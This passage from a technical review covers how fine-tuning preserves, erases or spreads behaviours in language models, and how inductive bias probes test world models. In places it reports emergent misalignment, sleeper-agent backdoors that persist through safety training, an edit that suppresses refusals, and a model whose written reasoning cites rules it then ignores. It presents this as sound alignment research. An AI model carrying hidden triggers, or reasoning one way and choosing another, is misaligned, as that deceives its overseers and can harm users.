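The change in depth supports this better than the overlap does. The overlap was low on every task for LLaMA, and for Qwen it was higher on the missing-phrase task than on the name task. The work on circuit discovery also found that two searches on a single model can disagree about which connections matter. But the connections that the two versions of Qwen shared on the name task were important. Removing them cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing equally many unshared connections left it at 92.4%.

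Kong and colleagues analysed only prompts that both versions answered correctly, which made up about 20% of the total on Countdown. The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the generation method at once, so the study doesn't show which of them caused the reorganisation.

Further training had opposite results in Xu's model and the converted models. A claim that a mechanism is stable therefore has to specify the training objective as well as the data, because testing the mechanism only on more text of the same kind doesn't show whether it would survive conversion.

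### Whether a surviving representation matters

Once a model stops producing a behaviour, what its activations still encode matters less if its weights will never change again. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules and let it write the second half. Nearly all the rules it used within the second half were kept ones, so seeing deleted rules did not bring them back. Luo and colleagues suggest that language models whose suppressed abilities other researchers have recovered by prompting are in the intermediate state between the two timescales, but their own network did not show this kind of recovery.

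Even in that test, the representations affected the output. The second half has to fit the symbol that the first half stands for, and the network usually wrote one that did, even when the first half used deleted rules. Much later in fine-tuning, many of the second halves it wrote no longer fit. A developer who checked only which rules the network wrote would have seen a stable result throughout and missed this second failure.

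The representations matter more if someone trains the model again. Luo and colleagues took networks from different points in fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the output at each level. Networks taken after the fast suppression but before the slow loss relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the highest level. Networks from the latest point relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and relearned the other three more slowly.

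The French results are consistent with this. A bilingual model that had trained on English alone for only 100 steps recovered its French almost immediately when it resumed training on bilingual text. After 1,000 or more steps of English, recovery took about as long as a model pretrained only on English took to learn French.

Jain and colleagues obtained a similar result with models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories that another language model judged to have a twist, for fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates.

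| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, method 1 | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned, method 2 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, method 3 | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second method gives the fairest comparison because it starts from the same share as the control. After 30 steps its share had risen to 56%, against 31% for the control, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The figures are noisy, as the drop from 88% to 50% in the third row shows. The first method had also left twists in 44% of the stories, so there was less to revive.

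Jain and colleagues infer from their results that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a superficially unrelated task. The recovery experiments described here are weaker evidence for that than for deliberate recovery, because the models were retrained on the ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. The experiments do show, as the example of the weights u and v did, that models with the same outputs can respond very differently to further training.

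Retraining can therefore help show whether an ability survived fine-tuning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on ordinary sums after Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it on sums in unfamiliar symbols. If a few training steps on ordinary sums restore its score, and a comparable model that never learned to add needs many more, its ability to add probably survived in some form.

A probe alone would not predict how fast a network relearns deleted rules. In the grammar experiment, relearning time began to rise while the linear probe could still read the rules' symbols almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that as well. At the lowest level of the grammar, this extra retraining always outweighed the benefit of the old representations, so the fine-tuned networks relearned those rules more slowly than a new network learned them. Luo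 and colleagues ran the relearning test with only one random seed, so the exact times could differ in another run.

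## How long behaviours added by fine-tuning last, and how far they spread

Developers also fine-tune models to add regularities that pretraining did not supply, such as an answer format or a rule of conduct. An added regularity can extend to every kind of question and still disappear after a little more training, so testers have to check separately how far it spreads and how long it lasts.

### Boxed answers outside mathematics

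In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured how far a formatting rule spreads. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 150 simple maths problems with worked solutions that put the final answer in a box. These examples fit "maths answers are in a box" and "all final answers are in a box" equally well. The researchers then asked the model questions from seven other fields, such as gift advice and technical help, and counted the boxed answers.

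In most versions of the training data, every solution began with the same added sentence. The table shows how the choice of sentence affected the results.

| Sentence at the start of every training solution | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
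| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other sentences that don't mention boxes | 21.5% to 24.7% |

Without an added sentence, the models mostly boxed only maths answers. With the policy statement, they boxed nearly all answers. De la Fuente and Conmy think this happens because a model that has just written that it boxes its answers tends to then box them. Starting the model's reply with that statement also made boxing more likely. The effect did not depend on the statement coming first, since a related model trained with it at varying positions boxed 95.6% of non-maths answers.

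They cannot explain the 62.5%. They suspect the sentence encourages the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer, so they don't regard it as truly neutral. The policy statement seems to add 84 points compared with examples alone, but it adds only 32 compared with the most effective sentence that doesn't mention boxes.

A related pattern appeared with a more complex behaviour, concern for animal welfare. Some training answers justified a recommendation by the animals' capacity to suffer, while others made the same recommendation for practical reasons such as cost or cleanliness. Models trained on the welfare reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts but still gave ordinary answers to coding and science questions.

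### Narrow training with broad effects

Behaviour can also spread where nobody wants it. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

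On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. This is probably the better guide to how widely the behaviour spread, because those questions could not have been picked for their striking answers. The text around the examples mattered here too, as it did for boxing. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not produce the effect.

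Useful behaviour can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying them, on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. They report that the training improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains they did not train on, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

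### Teaching a rule through documents

Midtraining is an attempt to control this spread. After pretraining and before most fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on documents that describe the intended behaviour, written like ordinary web text rather than as requests and replies. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed a version that uses documents about the specification the model should follow. They found that such documents can shape what a model learns from later examples.

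Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this idea in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of rules, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one set and some general instruction tuning, each model was trained on the same 8,192 sample assignments, in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter and the price favoured different crews. GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the charter in 90% of these cases after midtraining on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% after midtraining on the other set. The documents therefore determined which pattern the models learned from the same examples.

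Midtraining was much less effective for rules that the later examples left out. In another experiment, the assignments followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter documents. For the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers used general descriptions of clerks who respect these two clauses instead of documents that showed clerks applying them.

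A similar test used an invented programming language, "Python 4", with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on examples of half the rules made the models use the other half less often, even though the midtraining documents had covered every rule.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that choose a safe action, another on 230,000 about systems that choose a harmful one, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions.

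The versions ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But on most of the broader chat tests, the two kinds of documents gave similar results, and on one test the model that had read about harmful systems behaved better. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across tests of models acting as agents. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they cover only one kind of document.

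### Wash-out by unrelated training

Early evidence suggested that added behaviours could be hard to remove. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and found that it persisted through safety training. This is plausibly because later training rarely changes a behaviour that its examples never trigger, much as fine-tuning on the reduced grammar left the deleted synonyms interchangeable for a long time.

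Behaviours without a trigger can be more fragile. De la Fuente and Conmy examined two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on answers written by Claude, another language model, that apply a philosophy of impermanence. The second version had also gone through midtraining on documents about the philosophy. Li and colleagues wanted to make the model less self-interested, so the test counted how often it committed murder or smuggled out protected data in simulated scenarios.

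De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further on generic instructions and Qwen3-32B's own answers, none of which concerned the philosophy. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the original improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. For example, if the philosophy had reduced misbehaviour from 40% to 10%, an 88% loss would bring it back to about 36%, and a 39% loss to about 22%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

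Learning the philosophy had made the models worse at difficult science questions. The generic training restored much of that ability while removing the intended behaviour, so a developer might have mistaken it for an improvement.

The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 generic examples answered by Qwen3-32B with 9,963 examples of the philosophy from the start, the resulting models misbehaved in 4% of the scenarios. When they added generic examples only after training on the philosophy, the rate was about 41%, close to that of the original Qwen3-32B. The two results come from different series of runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

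### A few contrary examples

The generic training erased the behaviour without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues tested later data that did contradict it, replacing 164 of the 8,192 sample assignments (2%) with cases where the charter and the price pointed to different crews and the clerk chose the cheaper one. The model that had read the charter documents followed the charter in 13% of test cases instead of 90%. The reverse change reduced the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

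The 2% figure understates the contrary evidence. The other 8,028 examples fit both policies, so every example that could distinguish the two supported the same one. Most of these results also come from a single training run.

The model trained with the contrary examples could still describe the charter's clauses, and its answers favoured rules over profit about as often as those of the model trained without them. Questioning the model would therefore not have revealed the change. Baines and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between what a model wrote and what it chose when they trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of sample assignments. Its written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word before it chose the cheapest crew anyway.

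Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked a different kind of added regularity, the opinions a model expresses. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families on one of two instruction datasets. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

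The fine-tuning data quickly set the model's stances. When a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

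Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. They report that this rarely changed the models' stances much, although one algorithm raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the mostly small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected replies usually expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference optimisation changed the models' stances by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

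### An edit that stays in the weights

Someone can also add a behaviour without training, by editing the weights directly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made five instruction-tuned models give shorter answers in this way. They ran each model on prompts that invite long answers, with and without an instruction to be brief, and recorded the activations. The average difference between the two sets gave a direction d, scaled to length 1, that stands for brevity. They then changed the matrices W through which layers pass on their results:

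W′ = W + a · d(dᵀW).

Here dᵀW is the part of W that writes along d, and a sets the strength of the edit. If a layer's output has a component of 2 along d, an edit with a = 0.5 raises it to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. The edit can only strengthen a signal the model already produces. Glass and colleagues chose the strength separately for each layer, so that answers got shorter but behaviour on unrelated prompts changed little.

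They then fine-tuned the edited models on general instructions. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would probably like them. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 questions that asked for a brief reply.

| Model | Before edit | After edit | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Effect kept after fine-tuning |
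|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | −3% |

The three Llama models kept the whole effect, and two of them gave even shorter answers after fine-tuning. SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original length. Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect, though its answers were so short from the start that the loss was about ten tokens.

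In SOLAR, the edit remained after further training. Glass and colleagues compared the strength of the edited matrices along d before the edit, after it, and after further training. In the brevity runs, training never reversed more than 0.1% of the change. Fine-tuning changed the weights 1.65 times as much along d as along random directions, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the ones that would have undone the edit. The old behaviour must therefore have returned through another mechanism, which the researchers did not identify.

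Another edit in the same study, which suppressed refusals, lost most of its effect after fine-tuning, although training undid only about 0.4% of the edits on average across all runs.

Reinforcement learning preserved brevity in all five models, but this is weak evidence that it disrupts the edit less than ordinary fine-tuning does, because it used different data, a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps. After reinforcement learning, answers averaged 95.9 tokens in unedited models and 59.4 in edited ones, so the edit was the main reason for the short answers. Glass and colleagues report no such control for answer length after ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the lengthening in SOLAR may have happened even without the edit.

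### Why some behaviours survive

Whether the later training data favour or oppose a behaviour explains much of this evidence. In all three models that Baines and colleagues compared, changing which policy the later examples favoured shifted behaviour more than large changes in the number of midtraining documents did. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, preference data had an effect when the paired replies differed in values. Glass and colleagues argue that an edit loses its effect where the training data oppose it, though they did not vary the amount of opposing data.

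The wash-out test seems to contradict this, because its examples were unrelated to the behaviour they erased. But Qwen3-32B had written the answers, so each example may have moved the model back toward how it responded before it learned the philosophy. If so, even training data that look neutral can affect whether a behaviour lasts, and a claim that a behaviour is stable has to include who or what wrote the data.

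The stage at which a model learns a behaviour might matter too. The midtrained model's lower wash-out fits this idea, but that model had also received more training on the same theme, which may be the reason. Learning the charter early did not protect it from 164 contrary examples. The values that Bhatia and colleagues studied lasted through the next stage mainly because that stage's data did not challenge them.

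A behaviour may also last longer, or return more easily, if it matches habits from pretraining. Glass and colleagues suggest that a model could recover an old behaviour through circuits it already has, which fits the finding that pretrained representations can outlast the behaviour they supported. The charter results also give some support to this idea. The same number of contrary examples lowered the charter policy by 77 points but the cheapest-crew policy by only 46, and Baines and colleagues expected their models to have some preference for profit from pretraining. However, choosing the lowest price is also simpler than applying the charter's clauses in order, which could explain the difference instead.

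An experiment could separate these explanations by adding two equally difficult behaviours to the same model, only one of which agrees with its pretrained habits, and then varying the share of contrary examples in later training. None of these studies did so, although Glass and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the amount of contrary data.

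## Fine-tuning on small tasks as a test of which law a model learned

When a model has seen only a few examples of a new task, its answers to other inputs depend largely on what it learned earlier. For example, Baines and colleagues' two models learned different policies from the same sample assignments because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this dependence into a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tune copies of a pretrained model on many small datasets that obey a postulated law, and check whether the copies extrapolate in line with that law.

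The test is called an inductive bias probe. The inductive bias of a learning method is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. Like the theorem on adaptive agents, the probe uses how a system adapts as evidence of what it has learned, but here the adaptation changes the weights.

### Two scores, worked out for four inputs

Each postulated law has a state, a summary of the input that contains everything the law depends on. In the simplest example, the input is a list of moves along a line of numbered positions, starting at position 1, and the state is the current position. "R" (one step right) and "RRL" (two right, one left) both end at position 2, so they have the same state.

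The tester gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on some inputs labelled this way, and records the copy's predictions for other inputs. Repeating this with new labels gives many copies and two scores:

- Respecting states: the probability that a copy gives the same prediction for two inputs in the same state.
- Distinguishing states: the probability that a copy gives different predictions for two inputs in different states.

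Suppose a model tracks the position correctly except that it treats RRL as if it ended at position 3. The table shows the predictions of four copies of this model, one for each way of labelling positions 2 and 3.

| Label of position 2, position 3 | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) | RRRL (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
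| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs share a state. Two of the four copies make the same prediction for R and RRL, and all four do for RR and RRRL, so the score for respecting states is 6/8 = 0.75. The other four pairs have different states. The predictions for R and RR differ in two copies, as do those for R and RRRL, while the prediction for RRL never differs from those for RR or RRRL, so the score for distinguishing states is 4/16 = 0.25.

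A model that tracked every position correctly would score 1 for respecting states and 0.5 for distinguishing them, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is the best value and 0 is the value for an uninformative model. Here, the rescaled scores are 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The scores are only useful together, because a model that always answers 0 gets rescaled scores of 1 and 0, and a model that guesses at random gets 0 and 1.

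The first score also measures how often a regularity holds, namely that inputs in the same state get the same answer. But the score is an average over many fine-tuning tasks, and a regularity is stable only if it holds after every one of them.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law.

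They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated every bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. It predicted positions in new solar systems very accurately. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,100 times smaller.

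Under Newton's law, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so inputs rarely share a state exactly, and the researchers used a graded version of the probe. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 examples labeled with a different linear function of the state. For each pair of inputs, they measured how far apart a copy's two predictions were, averaged over the copies. They compared this with the same measure for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

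In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself, using the eight planets of our solar system and the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle given the same share of labels did well.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 one-planet systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of values, on the predictions. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time, but five samples of the transformer's predictions gave five different formulas.

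| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Only two of the formulas contain the distance. The second is practically constant, at about 0.54 for every planet, because the planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass.

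Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, or "galaxy". But according to their appendix, each galaxy is 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set. The same weights produced all the predictions, so the five laws in the table are bad summaries of one function. This is good evidence that the function is not Newton's law, but weak evidence that the model switches between laws.

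The force-size test was also harder for the transformer than for the oracle. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could infer it from the positions. The transformer had to learn the mass from two labelled points in each test system, while the oracle received it as input. A further experiment largely removes this objection. The researchers pretrained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved visibly, and its inductive bias was still poor. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ · e^(−r). Between distances of 5 and 10, this force falls to less than 1% of its value at 5, whereas Newton's falls to a quarter.

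Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, on five solar systems. They gave each model the positions at 450 points in each system and the forces at ten of those points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most predictions for the other points were poor too. The test was small and involved no fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about current models.

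### Legal moves instead of the board

The researchers ran the probe on two more domains, the line of positions described above and Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. In Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board. They trained five types of network on 20 million games to predict the next move, and over 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves.

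The table compares these networks with networks of the same type that were fine-tuned on the same small tasks from random weights. The last two columns give accuracy on a separate task, judging from the moves which player has more tiles.

| Network | Respecting states: untrained | pretrained | Distinguishing states: untrained | pretrained | Who has more tiles: untrained | pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
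| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Pretraining made every network except the transformer better at respecting the board, but it made all five worse at distinguishing boards. The untrained RNN's score of 0.99 for distinguishing boards means little, because its low score for respecting the board suggests that it was close to guessing.

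The scores also don't predict how well a network learns new tasks, at least in the way the researchers suggest. They combine the two scores into the ratio respecting / (1 − distinguishing) and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance on three tasks, including the one in the table, but they don't give the signs. Recalculating the accuracy correlations from the published values of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to learn the tasks less well. The untrained RNN accounts for much of this effect, with a ratio of 22.8 against at most about 4.5 for the others. However, every pretrained network beat its untrained counterpart on all three tasks, so pretraining had taught the networks something useful about the board.

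Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by which moves are legal next, since predicting the next move requires nothing more. On the line with five positions, for example, the walker can go left or right from positions 2, 3 and 4, but only one way from 1 and 5. A network that tracks only legal moves would treat the middle three positions as the same. To test this, they split the pairs of inputs in different states by whether the two states had the same legal moves. On Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing states was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest. On the line, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five networks had this gap in both domains. If the networks used only legal moves, the score for pairs with the same legal moves would be close to 0, so they must also have kept some other information about the state.

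The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba networks to reconstruct the whole board. Even when a reconstruction was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias in a transformer trained on Othello to the part of the training gradient that directly rewards features useful for the next move.

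### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. Each of the 7,000 bins is 0.014 astronomical units wide (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), but the network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each. It therefore has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

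Using the published model, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation between these learned lists and the true coordinates. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 means that the relation recovers the coordinates exactly. When they mapped a circular orbit through it, they got a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, which a network cannot calculate accurately without an accurate map.

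They studied how such a map develops in small transformers trained on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins therefore shrinks the shortfall about 2.5-fold, and doubling the data shrinks it about 2.2-fold. At larger scales, more data helped much less, while cutting the bins from 7,000 to 128 still helped a lot. But fewer bins make the predictions coarser.

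Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because small errors build up when a model continues an orbit from its own predictions, and numbers, unlike tokens, aren't rounded to a fixed set of values. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect ones. With a well-chosen amount of noise, the models that used numbers predicted orbits better than those that used tokens at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse when the training set was large, which fits the earlier finding.

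Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law until the researchers also shortened its context, the number of past positions it can see. They used linear probes to look in the activations for the force and for the shape of the orbit's ellipse.

| Past positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

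With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two, it has too little of the curve for that. For a short time step Δt, however, it can use

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration (force per unit of mass) bends the path. In the researchers' data, Δt is 0.2 and the acceleration at distance 1 is 1, so the acceleration term there is about 0.04. A network that leaves this term out makes an error of that size at every step.

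This reply narrows the first paper's conclusion by showing that a transformer can learn to encode the force if its inputs preserve distances and its context suits the law. The original model still failed to do so, and the reply adds support for the view that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a model has learned the underlying law. The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately than those with short ones but encoded the force less precisely, so a developer who selected models by prediction error would choose the long-context networks, which fit ellipses.

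Liu and colleagues' evidence also has limits. They used linear probes and did not fine-tune their models on forces, so they haven't shown that the two-position network would pass the test the original one failed. All their planets orbit a star of the same mass, so acceleration depends only on position. In the original data the star's mass varies tenfold, and a network would need at least three positions to infer it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but did not test this.

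### When fine-tuning erases what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to using fine-tuning as the test. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. Across 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.65 after fine-tuning only the last layer and 0.05 after fine-tuning all the weights. A linear fit to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to recover with a linear fit.

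Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning altered mainly the later layers, and that the neurons that changed most became worse at encoding speed and distance but not mass. They attribute these changes to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun, whereas pretraining had covered a wide range of masses. They conclude that fine-tuning overwrote knowledge the model already had.

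There are reasons to be cautious about how much this explains. In the solar-system test, all the stars had the same mass, but Vafa and colleagues drew the masses in their force-size test from the same range as in pretraining, and the transformer failed that test too. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for adaptation, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues selected. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, a higher learning rate destroyed old representations much sooner. The law the probe recovered is also only approximate. The best formula adds a term of 0.1/r² to a sine expression that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². In the simplest formula, the force grows with distance.

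These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 for a linear fit, so the original network probably encoded the force only roughly, much less precisely than a network with a context of two.

Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned a law before fine-tuning when it hadn't. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate exploding stars, and none predicted the explosions well. A linear probe for the gas's energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network had learned the task from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning an untrained network in the same way, as in the Othello table, would show whether this was the reason.

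Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested how much the training setup affects the result. They kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction, but had one version predict each planet's movement relative to its star, with an added objective that linked a planet's representations at successive times. They then fine-tuned every version on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored each predicted direction by its cosine with the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle.

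| Test | Plain next-token model | Relative positions and extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits used for fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More elongated orbits, no further training | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star twice as heavy, no further training | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The modified model was better in 12 or 13 of the 16 cases in each test, but the comparison used one pretraining run per version. The training setup matters, yet these changes left the model far from Newton's law, since a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees.

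### Choosing between fine-tuning and probing

Results from the inductive bias probe depend on the fine-tuning procedure, even without the extreme settings that Internò and colleagues may have used. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Othello transformer on 10 examples, it scored 0.86 for respecting states and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Each pair of scores applies only to the procedure that produced it, so comparisons between models are fair only if the settings match.

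The probe also requires someone to propose a state to test. A low score shows that the model doesn't extrapolate from that state, but not what it uses instead. Vafa and colleagues could test for legal moves only because they had thought of them, and they call this a limitation.

Even perfect scores cannot distinguish two laws that divide the inputs into the same states, because the two scores depend only on which inputs share a state. For example, Kepler's description of an orbit (the ellipse, the time it takes to complete, and the planet's place on it) determines Newton's (the planet's position and velocity and the star's mass), and vice versa. Only the graded version can distinguish them, because it tests which functions the model learns easily, and forces are simpler to write in Newton's variables.

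The inductive bias probe is insensitive to how a model encodes its state, which can also be an advantage. Vafa and colleagues point out that linear probes for the Othello board give different results depending on whether the tester labels tiles as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. Both labelings contain the same information, so the inductive bias probe treats them alike. A probe that reads activations can find several states in them without showing which one the model relies on. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of physics in video-generation models, therefore also removes the decoded signal from the activations to see whether the model's predictions get worse.

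A linear probe measures what a network represents, while the inductive bias probe measures which assumptions it uses to generalize when it learns something new, so their results can differ without either being wrong. The network trained on Waterbirds represented the birds well, but its output often followed the background. Similarly, the orbit model may contain a rough estimate of the force that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unused or destroys. The frozen-network result is relevant if a developer plans to read the force from the activations without changing the weights, but the failure on forces matters more if the plan is to fine-tune the model on a few measurements and trust its predictions elsewhere, because the test follows the same steps.

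## Checking a regularity in a trained model, and again after fine-tuning

The best way to check a regularity depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. Tests on random inputs can put an upper bound on how often the regularity fails, but only for the distribution those inputs came from. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, but current tools can produce one only for fairly small networks. Tests that change activations can support a claim about the mechanism behind the regularity. All of these results hold only for the weights that were checked, so after fine-tuning a tester has to work out which ones still apply.

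### Random inputs without a failure

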